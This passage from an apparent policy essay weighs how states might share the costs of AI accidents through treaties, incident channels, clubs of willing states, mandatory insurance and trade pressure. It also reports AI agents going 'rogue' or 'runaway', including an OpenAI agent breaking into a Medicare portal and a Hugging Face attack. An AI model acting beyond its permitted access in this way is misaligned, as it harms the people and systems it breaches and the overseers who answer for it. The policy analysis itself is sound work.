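Five treaties are too few to show which feature matters most, and several of the features occur together. Still, the successful treaties covered a narrow danger and offered some protection in return to the countries expected to pay. A treaty on all harm from AI would be much like Lugano. States would be more likely to agree to a treaty that covered only large accidents caused by a developer's own agents and made companies pay first. As with the Basel protocol, though, the danger would come mainly from a few countries that expected to pay.

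### What governments had agreed by late 2026

At a summit in Washington in September, Trump and Xi Jinping set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents between the United States and China, the two main home states of AI developers. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which differ mainly in terminology. Both include the dialogue and the channel, but neither arrangement covers compensation.

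The next exchange was due in November in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit on the 18th and 19th. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing models and keeping humans in control. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The agenda Bessent described did not include payments to victims.

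Bessent favours liability at home. In *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, he said developers should be liable when their agents go rogue, and that the Hugging Face attack was the responsibility of OpenAI's management, "not a bunch of agents". But Trump has rejected international control, telling the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States opposed any "globalist scheme" for AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). Before the summit he said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi put more emphasis on human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

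A day before Trump's UN speech, Finland and Norway launched a rival approach. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) carried the names of leaders from 20 countries, including Finland and Norway, and of the European Commission's president. The leaders asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and verify compliance. The text does not mention liability or compensation.

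Most of the signatories are closer to being users of AI than developers. They include Kenya and Australia, where OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that safeguards need international cooperation because the risks cross borders (The Straits Times, *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*). The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). Norway's prime minister compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (News, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026). That agency also looks after several nuclear liability treaties, so an AI version could later handle compensation.

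France came closer to addressing cost-sharing on 9 November with the Paris Call for AI safety. The policymakers who signed it promised to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). They said they wanted to protect the people affected and give companies legal certainty, which is roughly the exchange a liability treaty would need. But a promise to clarify responsibility is much smaller than a promise to pay, and the call is not binding. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology law centre at the University of Ottawa, doubted that the call would work without regulators to follow it up.

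The American Treasury secretary took part in the Paris meeting, but his government did not sign the declaration. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies as signatories, while Global News also lists Japan. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but Google and Meta did not. Some leading developers have therefore accepted more in principle than the US government, which has the power to bind them.

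### Warnings before payments

Countries that cannot agree on payment may still agree to warn each other, as they did after Chernobyl. They adopted a treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents within five months, and about 130 states, including the United States, Russia and China, now belong to it. The convention that set up a joint compensation fund for nuclear accidents took until 1997 to negotiate and until 2015 to come into force, and it has far fewer members.

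Warning another country about an AI accident could save victims more than paying them later would. If American officials learned that an agent had entered a Chinese hospital supplier's network, a prompt warning could let hospitals disconnect from it before the agent reached them. The warning would also identify the source of the harm, which a foreign victim might otherwise never discover.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree which ones to pass on. He thought an agent's unauthorised access to computers in either country was a likely trigger. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital. A channel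 with that focus would not have covered the Medicare breach.

A duty to pay could make warnings less candid, because each message might become evidence in a claim. The two governments could agree that a warning is not an admission of fault and still let victims obtain the underlying records from the developer. But Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that September's limited results might already be close to the most the two countries could manage, VOA reported.

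### A club of willing states

A smaller group of states could start sharing costs without the United States and China. Norway plans to make frontier AI safety its priority when it chairs Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). On 12 November, Norway and Britain agreed to explore closer work on testing and security in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. The statement does not list compensation among the areas for cooperation.

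A club of countries could go further, as Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden did in a 1974 convention. It lets a person harmed by pollution from another member country claim in that country's courts, on terms at least as good as those for local victims. It did this without setting up a fund or a new court. Countries could write a similar rule for AI quickly, but it would do little about accidents involving frontier AI unless a country with leading developers joined.

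Britain, France and Canada have their own AI companies and might be easier to recruit than a superpower. The United States could also offer foreign victims equal treatment without a treaty. Its Oil Pollution Act lets them claim compensation if their country offers Americans a comparable remedy, among other conditions. A liability law for AI could include the same rule. This would fit Bessent's support for holding developers liable and would not put an international body in charge.

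A club may not have to be large to affect a developer's choices. In the ten-billion-dollar example, if victims in the developer's own country can collect in full, the firm already expects to pay $20 million. It would then buy the $30 million of testing if foreign victims could collect more than $10 million of their $80 million expected loss. A club would be enough if its members suffered more than an eighth of that loss and always collected. If victims at home could not collect, the firm would bear only its own expected loss of $2 million, and the club's members would have to suffer more than 35% of the foreign loss.

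Countries outside the club would benefit from the testing without paying for it. This would make them safer but give them less reason to join. The club could respond by paying only for damage in member countries, as the joint nuclear fund does.

Developers could also commit voluntarily to compensating victims. After the *Torrey Canyon* spill, tanker owners set up a voluntary scheme in 1969 to pay for pollution. It ran until 1997, by which time the treaties had largely replaced it. In 2010, six large biotechnology companies began a contractual scheme that lets a state claim compensation from a member whose genetically modified organisms damage its biodiversity. The AI companies that signed the Paris Call could promise to accept arbitration with any foreign victim of their runaway agents, but this would cover only the firms already most willing to cooperate.

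### Insurance as the price of entry

User states have more leverage over developers that want to sell to them. They could require developers to carry insurance, to let victims sue the insurer directly and to accept the authority of local courts before selling there. The developers' home states would not have to sign an agreement.

After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, the United States required owners of oil tankers to prove that they could pay for a spill. The insurers that covered most of the world's tankers refused to provide the guarantees, partly because victims could have sued them directly. Some in the industry predicted that oil deliveries would stop when the rule took effect for tankers at the end of 1994, but new companies sold the guarantees and deliveries continued.

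Few countries have a market as valuable as America's. Suppose a developer earns $5 million a year in a small country, and the insurance required there would cost $8 million. The developer would leave, and the country would lose the product. If ten such countries accepted a single policy that cost $20 million, the developer would still earn $30 million from the group after paying for insurance, and would have reason to stay. The EU's market is large enough for it to set terms alone, and countries with smaller markets could copy those terms.

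If a state charges a foreign developer, the developer's home state may retaliate. In 2012, the EU began charging airlines for emissions on all flights to and from its airports, including the parts outside Europe. China told its airlines not to comply, and Congress passed a law that allowed the American government to bar its airlines from complying. That November, the European Commission proposed suspending the rule for intercontinental flights, and the EU has exempted most of them since. Canada withdrew a tax on large digital companies in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

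A government can also restrict what its developers sell abroad. According to The Tribune's *Geopolitical conflicts, AI reshape global security; need “institutionalised” public-private cooperation*, the World Economic Forum cited a case in which American export controls forced Anthropic to temporarily suspend access to its Fable and Mythos models. A country whose hospitals depended on an American model would have to consider that risk before it demanded insurance. It would be safer if it could switch to a model from another country.

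Some developers would escape the insurance condition. A company could sell through a subsidiary with little money unless the rules required its parent to be insured too. Developers that give their models away have no sales to lose. Runaway agents can also reach countries where their developer sells nothing. The condition would work best if the insurance covered internal tests as well as products on sale.

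### Trade pressure on China

Some supporters of slowing the AI race want the United States to use trade pressure to make China restrain its developers. Unlike damages, a tariff can penalize dangerously fast development before an accident happens, and it would not require China to accept any court's authority.

The invented game for two developers suggests that this pressure would work better if the United States also slowed down. With the United States and China as the two players and D at 200, China gains 6 by being fast if the United States is safe, so a tariff that cost it more than 6 would change its choice. If the United States is fast, the tariff would have to cost China more than 21. American officials would also need to know whether China was racing, which is hard to tell from outside a laboratory.

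Trump has not asked for this kind of restraint, and both countries have recently been trying to calm their trade dispute. In October 2025, China announced tighter export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and many electronics. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff, and the two sides agreed a truce within weeks. They have since extended it by two months beyond 10 November 2026, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and at the September summit they arranged to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods from each country. The same summit produced the AI dialogue and incident channel, so the United States could lose early warnings of AI incidents, as well as access to rare earths, in a new trade fight.

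China could also evade much of the pressure. Its exporters can send goods through third countries, and a tariff on machinery or toys would hurt companies that have no influence over an AI laboratory. The threat of losing American customers would matter little to a Chinese developer that gives its models away, and not at all to a military project.

The United States could instead offer to lower existing tariffs or relax its controls on advanced chips if China accepted limits and inspections. China would have less reason to retaliate against an offer than a threat. But the chips would give Chinese developers more computing power, so if the inspections failed, the deal would have helped China develop AI faster.
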